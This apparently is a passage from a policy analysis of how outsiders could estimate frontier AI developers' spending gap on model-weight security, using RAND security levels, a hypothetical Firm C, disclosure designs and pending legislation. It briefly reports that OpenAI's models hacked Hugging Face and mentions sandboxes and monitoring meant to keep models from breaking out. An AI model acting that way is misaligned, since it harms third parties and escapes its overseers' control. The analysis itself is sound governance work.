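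*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also devotes about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages to risks. Anthropic warns, for instance, that misbehaving models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems," since its models write much of its code. Investors learn of a possible way into those systems, but not how well Anthropic guards it. Mowshowitz considers S-1s mostly repetitive boilerplate, with some parts that deserve attention. The format encourages repetition, because a company that warns of every conceivable danger is harder to accuse of hiding one. The S-1 also doesn't have to include the annual cybersecurity description, which a newly listed company doesn't have to provide until its first annual report.

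Insurance premiums could be another way to put a price on weak security, since an insurer that examined a firm's defenses would charge more for a badly protected one. But there may be no premium to observe for the losses that matter most here. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### What developers have said about cost

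OpenAI has said more than most developers about the cost of security, but it has not given a total. After its models hacked Hugging Face, it introduced stricter controls on training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company's statement that these required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." The controls also use "meaningful compute." The only dollar figure is in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), where outside experts say the computing for the investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which doesn't include the cost of preventing such incidents.

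Even an exact total wouldn't show how much a developer spends on protecting model weights. For its Astra model, OpenAI lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" alongside isolated testing environments, restricted network access, monitoring and sandboxes (closed-off spaces in which a model can run code). Most of these measures are meant to keep a model from breaking out, but some also make the weights harder to steal. If a network restriction does both, an accountant could reasonably count all, half or none of its cost as weight protection. Regulators who want comparable figures would have to prescribe how to divide such shared costs.

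Delay is harder still to price. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built new monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. An outsider could start from the cost of idle machines. The research group Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run. If a 100-megawatt cluster stood idle for two weeks, the cost would be

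100 × $8.5 million × 2/52 ≈ $33 million.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) looks at lost value instead. It estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late costs more than $500 million over the center's life, or about $19 million for two weeks if the loss grows evenly with the delay. The two approaches give fairly similar estimates, but neither fits OpenAI's case closely. OpenAI's smaller training runs continued, so some of the machines probably had other work. But a late model may lose customers to a rival, which could cost far more than idle chips.

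OpenAI also has reasons to emphasize its costs. In the same month, it asked California to require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect established developers by burdening smaller ones, though he added that the protections may also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that large firms can absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often can't. These incentives don't make "great cost" untrue, but an outsider can't convert the phrase into a number.

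The most usable figure remains Anthropic's 2025 statement that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security and related roles. If a firm with the same share had 3,000 employees and each security job cost it $600,000 a year (both numbers are invented), its annual security payroll would be 3,000 × 0.052 × $600,000, or about $94 million. This estimate leaves out buildings, hardware, contractors and the time researchers lose to security procedures, and it covers the protection of customer data and office laptops as well as model weights.

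### Published prices for higher security levels

To estimate the gap in money, an outsider needs to know the cost of moving from one security level to the next. RAND wrote in its 2024 report that if AI advances quickly, sufficient security will require much more investment than firms appeared to be on track to make, but it gave no amount. A summary of the forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* mentions five years of research and "massive investment" for SL5, also without a dollar amount.

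The only large figure comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the IFP essay that explains why developers may underinvest in security. In it, Nevo, who helped write RAND's scale, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would require "tens of billions" of dollars. The US government would own them and build them with private partners after testing smaller prototypes.

Nevo doesn't show how this figure was calculated, and it may consist mostly of things a developer would buy anyway, such as chips and electricity. At Epoch AI's rate, owning and running an ordinary one-gigawatt data center for five years also costs tens of billions of dollars ($42.5 billion). The spending gap should include only the extra cost of making the data center secure, which could be a small part of Nevo's figure.

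The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues helps identify what the extra money would buy. Sensitive zones need walls, floors and ceilings without gaps, radio shielding, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and no wireless devices. Chips have to protect a model even if the computer around them is compromised. Current commercial chips don't fully do this, and new hardware features take years to develop, so a developer has to negotiate with chipmakers long before it needs the features.

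Some of these items are cheap by comparison. For example, the standard calls for at least two people with the highest clearance to be present in a sensitive zone at all times. If the zone operates around the clock and each person works 1,800 hours a year, this takes 2 × 8,760 / 1,800, or about ten people. At an assumed $400,000 each, they cost roughly $4 million a year, less than half the yearly cost of a single megawatt of computing.

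Slower research may be the larger cost. The standard forbids interactive coding inside the enclaves that hold the weights, so researchers there can't type a command and immediately see what it does. If this makes a team 10 percent less productive, the loss won't appear in any budget. Incident response has a similar hidden cost. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data center security standards for AI* notes that decisions about containing an intrusion are harder when stopping the machines wastes expensive computing time, and that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle the amount of data.

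According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), developers could use proven technology to build SL5 facilities today if they only run finished models there. RAND had judged SL5 impossible in 2024. The new design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer that trains new models every few months needs a more flexible design, which would probably cost more.

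No published figures for the cost of each security level are good enough to base an estimate on yet, so the costs in the following example are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

### An estimate from public documents

Firm C is a hypothetical large frontier developer with 200 megawatts of computing capacity. It states in its framework that it protects its weights against "criminal groups and other non-state actors" and cites a SOC 2 Type II report, which mainly shows that the firm followed its own procedures. An outsider with only these documents could make the following assumptions.

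1. *Achieved level (a):* between 2 and 4. A firm with a SOC 2 report probably has the basic controls, so level 1 is unlikely. Level 4 is generous, given that no public estimate puts any developer there, but Firm C may have defenses it doesn't describe.
2. *Required level (r):* 5, on the assumption that Firm C is close to automating its AI research.
3. *Capacity to protect (M):* between 50 and 200 megawatts. If only the newest internal models need SL5, one research cluster of 50 megawatts may be enough. If the models it sells need it too, the protection has to cover everything.
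4. *Extra cost per megawatt over five years (p):* $0.5 million to $1 million for the step up to level 3, $1 million to $3 million for the step up to level 4, and $5 million to $20 million for the step up to level 5.

The last step, to SL5, is the most expensive because it involves new buildings and special chips. At Epoch AI's rate, a megawatt costs $42.5 million over five years, and this step adds between 12 and 47 percent to that cost. The model simplifies by treating all costs as proportional to capacity, although the cost of vetting staff, for example, doesn't double when a firm doubles its machines.

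The gap in levels is r − a, so it lies between one and three. The gap in money is the capacity multiplied by the price of every step the firm still has to take:

spending gap = M × (pₐ₊₁ + … + pᵣ).

In the cheapest case, Firm C is already at level 4 and only 50 megawatts need protection, so it pays 50 × $5 million = $250 million. In the most expensive case, it is at level 2 and has to protect all 200 megawatts at the highest prices, so it pays 200 × ($1 million + $3 million + $20 million) = $4.8 billion, which is 19.2 times as much.

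That ratio is the product of three uncertainties. The capacity is uncertain by a factor of 4, and so is the price of the last step. The achieved level adds a factor of 1.2, because the two lower steps raise the highest price per megawatt from $20 million to $24 million:

4 × 4 × 1.2 = 19.2.

Multiplying the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. If each range covers 90 percent of the likely values, the inputs are independent, and each roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the spending gap spans a factor of about 7. An outsider could use that narrower range, but would have to defend the added assumptions. Independence is especially doubtful, because a firm that has neglected its insider controls may also have lost track of where its weights are.

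### The same estimate with better information

Suppose that Firm C has signed the EU Code and submitted a Model Report. The report states the firm's Security Goal, which names the same non-state attackers as the framework, and describes every control the firm has implemented. It includes no hardware limit on outgoing data, which RAND lists for SL4, so officials at the AI Office conclude that Firm C is at level 2 or 3. They are assuming that the firm hasn't achieved the SL4 outcome by other means, but the Code gives it strong reason to describe any such means.

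Officials also use their power to request information. Firm C keeps a registry of the devices that store its weights, as the Code requires, and the registry shows that its most sensitive models are on at least 100 megawatts of machines. The gap is now two or three security levels. In money, the gap is between $600 million (100 megawatts × $6 million per megawatt) and the same maximum of $4.8 billion.

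Finally, an auditor with a confidentiality agreement spends several weeks inside the firm and has testers try to take the weights. They find that 400 employees can copy checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model that a developer saves during training so that training can resume after a failure. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, existing data center standards do not adequately cover access to checkpoints, so Firm C could have passed its SOC 2 audit without anyone noticing the problem.

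The auditor puts the firm at level 2, whatever its other defenses, because so many insiders can take a copy. The auditor also finds that 150 megawatts need protection. The gap is three levels, and closing it costs $6.5 million to $24 million per megawatt, or $975 million to $3.6 billion in total.

| Who is estimating | Achieved level | Gap in levels | Capacity to protect | Gap in money over five years | Highest ÷ lowest |
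|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 50 to 200 MW | $250 million to $4.8 billion | 19.2 |
| AI Office | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 100 to 200 MW | $600 million to $4.8 billion | 8.0 |
| Auditor | 2 | 3 | 150 MW | $975 million to $3.6 billion | 3.7 |

The gap in levels shrinks from three possible values to two and then to one. The estimate in money improves too, but the auditor's highest figure is still almost four times the lowest. All the remaining uncertainty is about prices, which the auditor can't learn by inspecting Firm C, because Firm C hasn't bought these protections yet. Quotes from builders and chipmakers, or the accounts of a pilot facility, would help more than a second audit.

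### Which missing fact matters most

Once the required security level is fixed, the gap in levels depends only on the achieved level, which is unknown. For the gap in money, an outsider can return to the public estimate and treat one unknown fact at a time as revealed.

| Fact revealed | Gap in money | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million to $4.8 billion | 19.2 |
| Achieved level is 2 | $325 million to $4.8 billion | 14.8 |
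| Capacity to protect is 150 MW | $750 million to $3.6 billion | 4.8 |
| Prices are in the middle of their ranges | $625 million to $3.05 billion | 4.9 |

The capacity and the prices each matter far more than the achieved level. They matter about equally only because the example makes both uncertain by a factor of 4. Firm C could find the capacity in its own records, but perhaps nobody knows the price of SL5 yet.

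The achieved level has a small effect only under the assumption that the last step costs much more than the others. Firms at levels 2 and 4 both have to take that step, so most of their cost is the same. If every step instead cost $5 million to $20 million per megawatt, a firm at level 2 would pay three times as much as a firm at level 4. The full range, including this factor of 3, would run from $250 million to $12 billion, a factor of 48.

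The required level can affect the estimate more than all of these facts, and an outsider can't discover it by investigating the firm. In its work on algorithmic secrets, RAND leaves that choice to each organization. Suppose a critic thinks Firm C needs only SL4 rather than SL5. With the auditor's facts, the gap falls from three levels to two, and the estimated cost falls from between $975 million and $3.6 billion to between $225 million and $600 million.

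The achieved level also matters much more under the SL4 standard. From the public documents alone, Firm C might already be at level 4 and have no gap, or it might be at level 2 and need to spend up to $800 million to reach level 4. Its framework doesn't state which level it has achieved, so readers can't tell whether it underinvests at all.

### Why silence is not weakness

A reader might notice that Firm C doesn't mention a hardware limit on outgoing data and conclude that it has none. How much that silence proves depends on how often firms with the control mention it. Let h be the share of similar firms that have the control and m the share of those firms that mention it. If no firm falsely claims to have it, then

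chance that a silent firm has the control = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)].

Suppose 30 percent of firms have the control, and 40 percent of those mention it in their public frameworks. If a firm's framework doesn't mention the control, the chance that the firm has it falls from 30 to 20 percent. A Model Report must describe every control the firm has implemented, so perhaps 95 percent of firms with the control would mention it there. If a firm's Model Report doesn't mention it, the chance falls from 30 to 2 percent. This is why the AI Office could rule out level 4 in the example while the public could not, even though neither document mentioned the control.

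Real documents are often ambiguous in this way. Anthropic covers the security of its weights in about two pages near the end of one of its risk reports, right after an entry that reads "Appendix redacted." Someone who ranked developers by pages on security would mark Anthropic down, although the section may be short because Anthropic was wary of helping attackers. A reader could just as easily make the opposite error and assume that the redacted pages describe impressive defenses, but the entry doesn't show what they are about.

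### Why spending is not protection

Suppose Firm C announces that it will double its yearly security budget from $200 million to $400 million. Over five years this adds $1 billion, slightly more than the auditor's lowest estimate of the spending gap. Firm C will still be at level 2 if 400 employees can still copy the checkpoints in five years, so an investor can't conclude from the budget alone that the firm is about to close the gap.

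The formula therefore leaves out the firm's current budget and counts only the cost of the steps the firm has yet to take. Subtracting the budget from the cost of SL5 would credit the firm for money that may have done nothing to protect its weakest route.

An outsider who tracked only spending could also miss one of the most valuable security improvements a firm could make. Firm C, for example, could cut the number of people who can copy checkpoints from 400 to 20 without buying much equipment. If such broad access were its only weakness below level 3, the firm would gain a level with barely any change to its security budget. Researchers would lose some convenience, which might be the main drawback.

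## Which further disclosures would make the gap measurable without helping attackers

An outsider could measure a developer's security gap by comparing the security level it needs with the level an independent auditor found it had reached. Publishing these two levels would do little to help attackers find a way in, though a low level might encourage some to try. Test results, access lists and descriptions of weak points would help attackers far more, so developers should give those only to a regulator. Anthropic's proposal for federal law would not require developers to publish either level, and a House bill from July would leave any such requirement to later regulations, if it came at all.

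### What attackers could learn

Suppose a firm has closed all but one of the 38 routes to model weights in RAND's catalog. A thief who tries the routes in random order would need 19.5 attempts on average to find the open one. If the firm published a list of its controls and weaknesses, a thief who read it would need only one attempt. The firm would also have fewer chances to notice the thief, since each failed attempt could be detected.

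A published level reveals much less than a list would. If an auditor puts the firm at level 3, the thief learns that an OC4 team could get in somewhere, but still has to find the route. Real thieves don't search at random, because they know that stolen passwords and bribed employees often work. A list would therefore save them fewer attempts than in the example, though it would still help them more than the level alone.

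Publishing the level could, however, help an attacker choose a target. Suppose two developers have equally good models, one at level 3 and the other at level 4, and an OC4 team can attack only one of them. Requiring the developers to publish their levels would let the team pick the weaker one every time, instead of guessing right half the time, which would double its chance of success.

A state that can attack both firms gains little from knowing which is weaker. The leading cyber powers run OC4 operations routinely, so they could try attacking every leading developer. Criminal groups may have the resources for only one attempt, and they would benefit from learning that a particular firm was below level 3. The objection is therefore strongest for the worst-defended firms.

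A regulator could protect those firms better by delaying publication than by publishing only levels of 3 or higher, because readers would soon infer that a missing level was a low one. It could give a firm six months to fix its weakest route before publishing its level, much as security researchers give a software company time to fix a flaw before announcing it. Six months is long enough to cut the number of people who can copy the weights but far too short to build an SL5 data center, so some published levels would still reveal a shortfall that the firm couldn't soon fix. Publishing levels for OpenAI and Anthropic might reveal little, since journalists have already reported that both are at or just below level 3.

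Another reply to the objection is that capable states already know much of what a firm would publish. This is plausible because they plant insiders and intercept communications, but outsiders can't check how much they know. Even a well-informed intelligence service could use a published list of the firm's controls to find routes of attack it had missed, and the list would also reach criminals and less capable states. The reply therefore justifies publishing broad facts, such as the attackers a firm plans for, but not its individual controls.

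Firms could instead give the details to a regulator. The regulator would then hold a record of every developer's weaknesses, which a foreign intelligence service might want more than access to any one firm. If the regulator's security were at level 2, an attacker could use its records to learn how to break into a firm at level 4. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the full results on the firm's premises and taking away only a summary. The public would still have to trust that the officials had read the results carefully.

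Firms may improve a fixed, published metric without improving their security. Suppose a regulator published how many people at each firm can copy the model weights. A firm with 400 such employees could restrict the permission to 20 administrators and have them copy checkpoints for any researcher who asked. The published number would fall by 95 percent, but the same researchers would still get copies.

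A security level based on attempted break-ins is harder to manipulate, since the testers could ask an administrator for a copy of the model. But a firm may choose lenient testers or keep them away from its weakest machines. Anthropic calls a similar problem in model testing "evaluator shopping." It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones to developers at random. The same method could work for security auditors if there were enough good ones.

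### What happened in other industries

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules that make American firms in high-risk industries adopt common security standards. In most of these industries, firms reported to an overseer and the public saw little. The table shows five of the industries.

| Industry | What firms report | Who checks | What reviewers found |
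|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contracting | Compliance with cybersecurity controls, to the Department of Defense | At first the contractors themselves, now independent assessors for many | Contractors had not consistently put the controls in place |
| Health care | Breaches, which the government lists publicly if they affect more than 500 people | At first the organizations themselves, later government auditors as well | Many organizations lacked basic safeguards, and the audits were too narrow |
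| Chemicals | A security plan for each high-risk site, to the Department of Homeland Security | Government auditors | The department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years |
| Payment cards | Compliance with a standard that the industry sets for itself | Assessors and automated network scans | Some scanners missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses got certificates |
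| Electricity | Compliance with standards that an industry body writes | The industry body and a federal regulator | The standards left out some recommended practices |

Defense contractors are the closest parallel to AI developers, because they too are private firms with information that foreign states want. The Department of Defense initially let them attest to their own compliance. In 2019, its inspector general audited a sample and found that some lacked even multifactor authentication. The audit also found poor management of software flaws and weak protection of sensitive information. The department then revised its certification scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, and many contractors now need a third-party assessment to be eligible for contracts.

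American health regulators also relied mostly on self-assessment until they began auditing a sample of organizations and found widespread noncompliance. These cases are good evidence against accepting AI developers' descriptions of their own security. xAI, for example, cites NIST 800-171, the standard the contractor rules are based on, but the 2019 audit suggests that such a statement means little unless someone checks it.

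Independent checks can fail too. As the payment card scanners show, a firm with weak security can get a certificate if the test is poor. Overseers may also have too few staff. Between 2010 and 2023 the health regulator lost 30 percent of its investigators, and at one point it had only 60 for more than a million organizations. Staffing would be less of a problem for an AI regulator, because there are so few frontier developers that it could examine each one closely.

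These regimes burden small firms most. According to Mitch and colleagues, many businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, report that security rules make it hard to enter defense contracting. After the initial expense, they must keep paying for upgrades, assessments and training, and some give up defense work. Cost is a weaker argument against auditing large frontier developers, which have far more money. Their harder problem may be finding auditors who can judge defenses against a foreign intelligence service.

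Mitch and colleagues couldn't draw firm conclusions about which of these regimes improved security most, because little information about the regulated firms' security is public. The audits show that many firms broke the rules, but a firm that follows all the rules might still fail to stop a skilled attacker. This uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about copying any of these regimes. It is also a reason to publish at least an audited security level, because outsiders can't tell whether the rules work if regulators keep every result secret.

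The United States has also published criticism of security in dangerous industries. The findings on chemicals and electricity in the table come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Even though hackers could use weaknesses in the grid to cause blackouts, the GAO reported publicly that the electricity standards were incomplete. Cybersecurity Dive describes a proposed federal bill that would have the GAO audit the measures protecting AI model weights. Such an audit could give the public an independent view of the whole industry, though not necessarily of each firm.

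### Five ways to disclose more

| Design | What it reveals, and to whom | Which of the five requirements it meets | Could New York do it by rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attacker and target level | The firm's aim, to everyone | Stated attacker; common scale if the regulator prescribes one; required level only in the firm's view | Probably |
| Audited level without the evidence | One number per firm, to everyone | Common scale, achieved level and independent checking | Probably not |
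| Spending and staffing returns | Each firm's figures, to the regulator; totals, to everyone | None, but they could improve cost estimates | Probably |
| Reports of any theft of weights | Each known theft, to the regulator; totals, to everyone | Some evidence of the achieved level | Uncertain |
| Results of attempted break-ins | Open routes and detection rates, to a government body | Achieved level, and independent checking if outsiders do the testing | Only for tests that firms already run |

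The first design takes the least effort and reveals very little to attackers. Anthropic made this kind of disclosure voluntarily in its ASL-3 standard, so at least one leading developer has found the risk acceptable. Its weakness, as with the EU Code's Security Goal, is that each firm chooses its own target.

The government could solve this by setting the required level itself, without any firm having to reveal anything. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels and publish within six months the safeguards each level requires. The levels are modeled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. If the safeguards included a RAND security level, everyone would know what protection a given model needs. However, the proposed hazard levels cover weapons of mass destruction,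 cyberattacks and loss of control, so a model that mainly speeds up AI research might rank low on all three and still be the one that a rival state most wants to steal.

An audited level meets the remaining requirements. The auditor would have to state the date and which models the level covers. Experts disagree about what it takes to reach SL4 and SL5, so two competent auditors might reach different conclusions about the same firm, and an auditor might only be able to report a range, such as "level 3 or 4." Readers would still learn more from that range than from any framework published so far. Mitch and colleagues outline an industry-run scheme with a public registry of certified developers. Because it would be voluntary, the firms with the weakest security might never apply.

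Publishing the hypothetical Firm C's audited level of 2 and required level of 5 would let the public calculate the same three-level gap that the auditor found. The public's estimate of the gap in money would still be very wide, because the capacity to protect and the prices would remain unknown.

Totals for spending and staffing wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose five developers report combined security spending of $1.5 billion. Each might spend $300 million, or one might spend $1.3 billion and the other four $50 million each. Readers couldn't tell which, although four of the five firms would be much worse off in the second case. Publishing totals for smaller groups would show more of the differences, but people could guess which firm was which. If a group had only two members, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

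Firms could report something more useful, namely what they paid for each completed security upgrade and how many megawatts it covered. The regulator could publish average prices without identifying anyone. Suppose these averages matched the middle of the ranges assumed for Firm C, $0.75 million per megawatt for the step up to level 3 and $2 million for the step up to level 4. The auditor's estimate for reaching SL4 would then shrink from a range of $225 million to $600 million to a single figure:

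150 × ($0.75 million + $2 million) ≈ $413 million.

The estimate for SL5 would still range from about $1.2 billion to $3.4 billion, because no developer could yet report what the last step costs.

Mandatory theft reports would help mainly after a theft, when even a single report could show the regulator which route a real attacker had used. Firms should report confidentially first, because a public notice could alert an intruder still inside the network that the firm had detected them.

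Test results would give a regulator the most detailed evidence of the level of security a developer has achieved. Government testers may be especially useful because they know how foreign intelligence services operate, and Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to such testing. Some firms might resist, since an agency that learns of a way into their systems could use it or pass it on. A European developer, for example, might not want American officials to have a list of its weaknesses.

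### What New York could do without new legislation

The first design best fits DIGIT's power to add reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably also require developers to report their spending, staffing and upgrade costs, and to submit copies of existing test results. It would first have to ensure that the state's public records law didn't expose the confidential figures.

A rule on thefts would be easier to challenge. The legislature made injury a condition for reporting thefts of weights, and a developer could argue that DIGIT may not remove that condition. DIGIT could reply that it was adding a separate report and leaving the definition unchanged. DIGIT's argument has a reasonable chance of succeeding, but an amendment would be safer.

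An annual security audit would probably need an amendment too, because the legislature removed an audit requirement when it rewrote the RAISE Act, and a court could treat that removal as deliberate. Mandatory break-in tests, which go well beyond reporting, would probably also need an amendment. In California, where the rulemaking power is much narrower, nearly all of these changes would need legislation.

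### What the federal proposals would add

Anthropic's June framework would require a security program that is robust to outsiders and insiders and "scaled to the consequences of compromise." This is more than SB 53 requires and more than Anthropic had proposed before. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the think tank CSIS, found security measures in all of them except an earlier Anthropic proposal.

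The June framework would improve the regulator's information more than the public's. Firms would describe their program publicly only "at a general level" and give the agency detailed documents on request. They wouldn't have to name an attacker or a security level. They would certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework. This resembles the self-attestation that failed for defense contractors, though it would carry penalties for material misrepresentation.

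Anthropic's most promising idea for measuring security is to have an independent evaluator read the unredacted version of a firm's risk report and publish a review that covers whether the redactions were appropriate and material. Readers would learn whether the hidden text changed the conclusion without seeing the text. However, the framework proposes this review for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, so it could omit theft of model weights. Extending the review to the security of the weights would give the public an independent opinion while revealing little to attackers.

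In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its text of July 22, contained several provisions on security:

- Large developers would describe how they secure "nonpublic model weights." This wording clearly includes models that customers use through an interface, which California's "unreleased" may not.
- Any unauthorized access to weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt.
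- Large developers would hire an outsider every year to audit whether they follow their own frameworks.
- A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and could use them to make firms name an attacker.

The July text also covered well-funded laboratories with few customers. A developer would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. The definition combined security spending with training and evaluation, so the total wouldn't reveal a security budget.

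The audits would have been less useful for measuring security than they sound. The auditor's staff needed expertise in the safety of frontier models, but people with that expertise can't necessarily test a network. For the largest developers, licensed verifiers would also have judged whether risk mitigation was adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. If the verifier thought the benefits were large enough, a developer could have passed with security that an OC4 team would defeat. Each verifier would have proposed its own metrics, so two firms' results might not have been comparable unless the regulator prescribed a common scale.

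Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so these provisions may have changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a release, and SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

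Their comparison covers testing, approval and liability, but not how developers must protect their weights. The bills may still contain such duties, because summaries often omit details. For example, a summary of the July bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a critical safety incident without mentioning unauthorized modification of weights, which the bill's text included.

The evaluators that SAFE AI would place inside companies could check a firm's security claims if their mandate covered security. They would also be new insiders, and a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit or hack an evaluator than an employee of the developer. Anthropic's framework addresses this danger by requiring outsiders with sensitive access to protect that access in proportion to the harm a compromise could cause.

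These bills would all take time to produce information. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of SAFE AI's measures would start only after 18 months. The White House has moved faster, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor hired to assess safety might test what a model can do without checking whether someone could steal the model.
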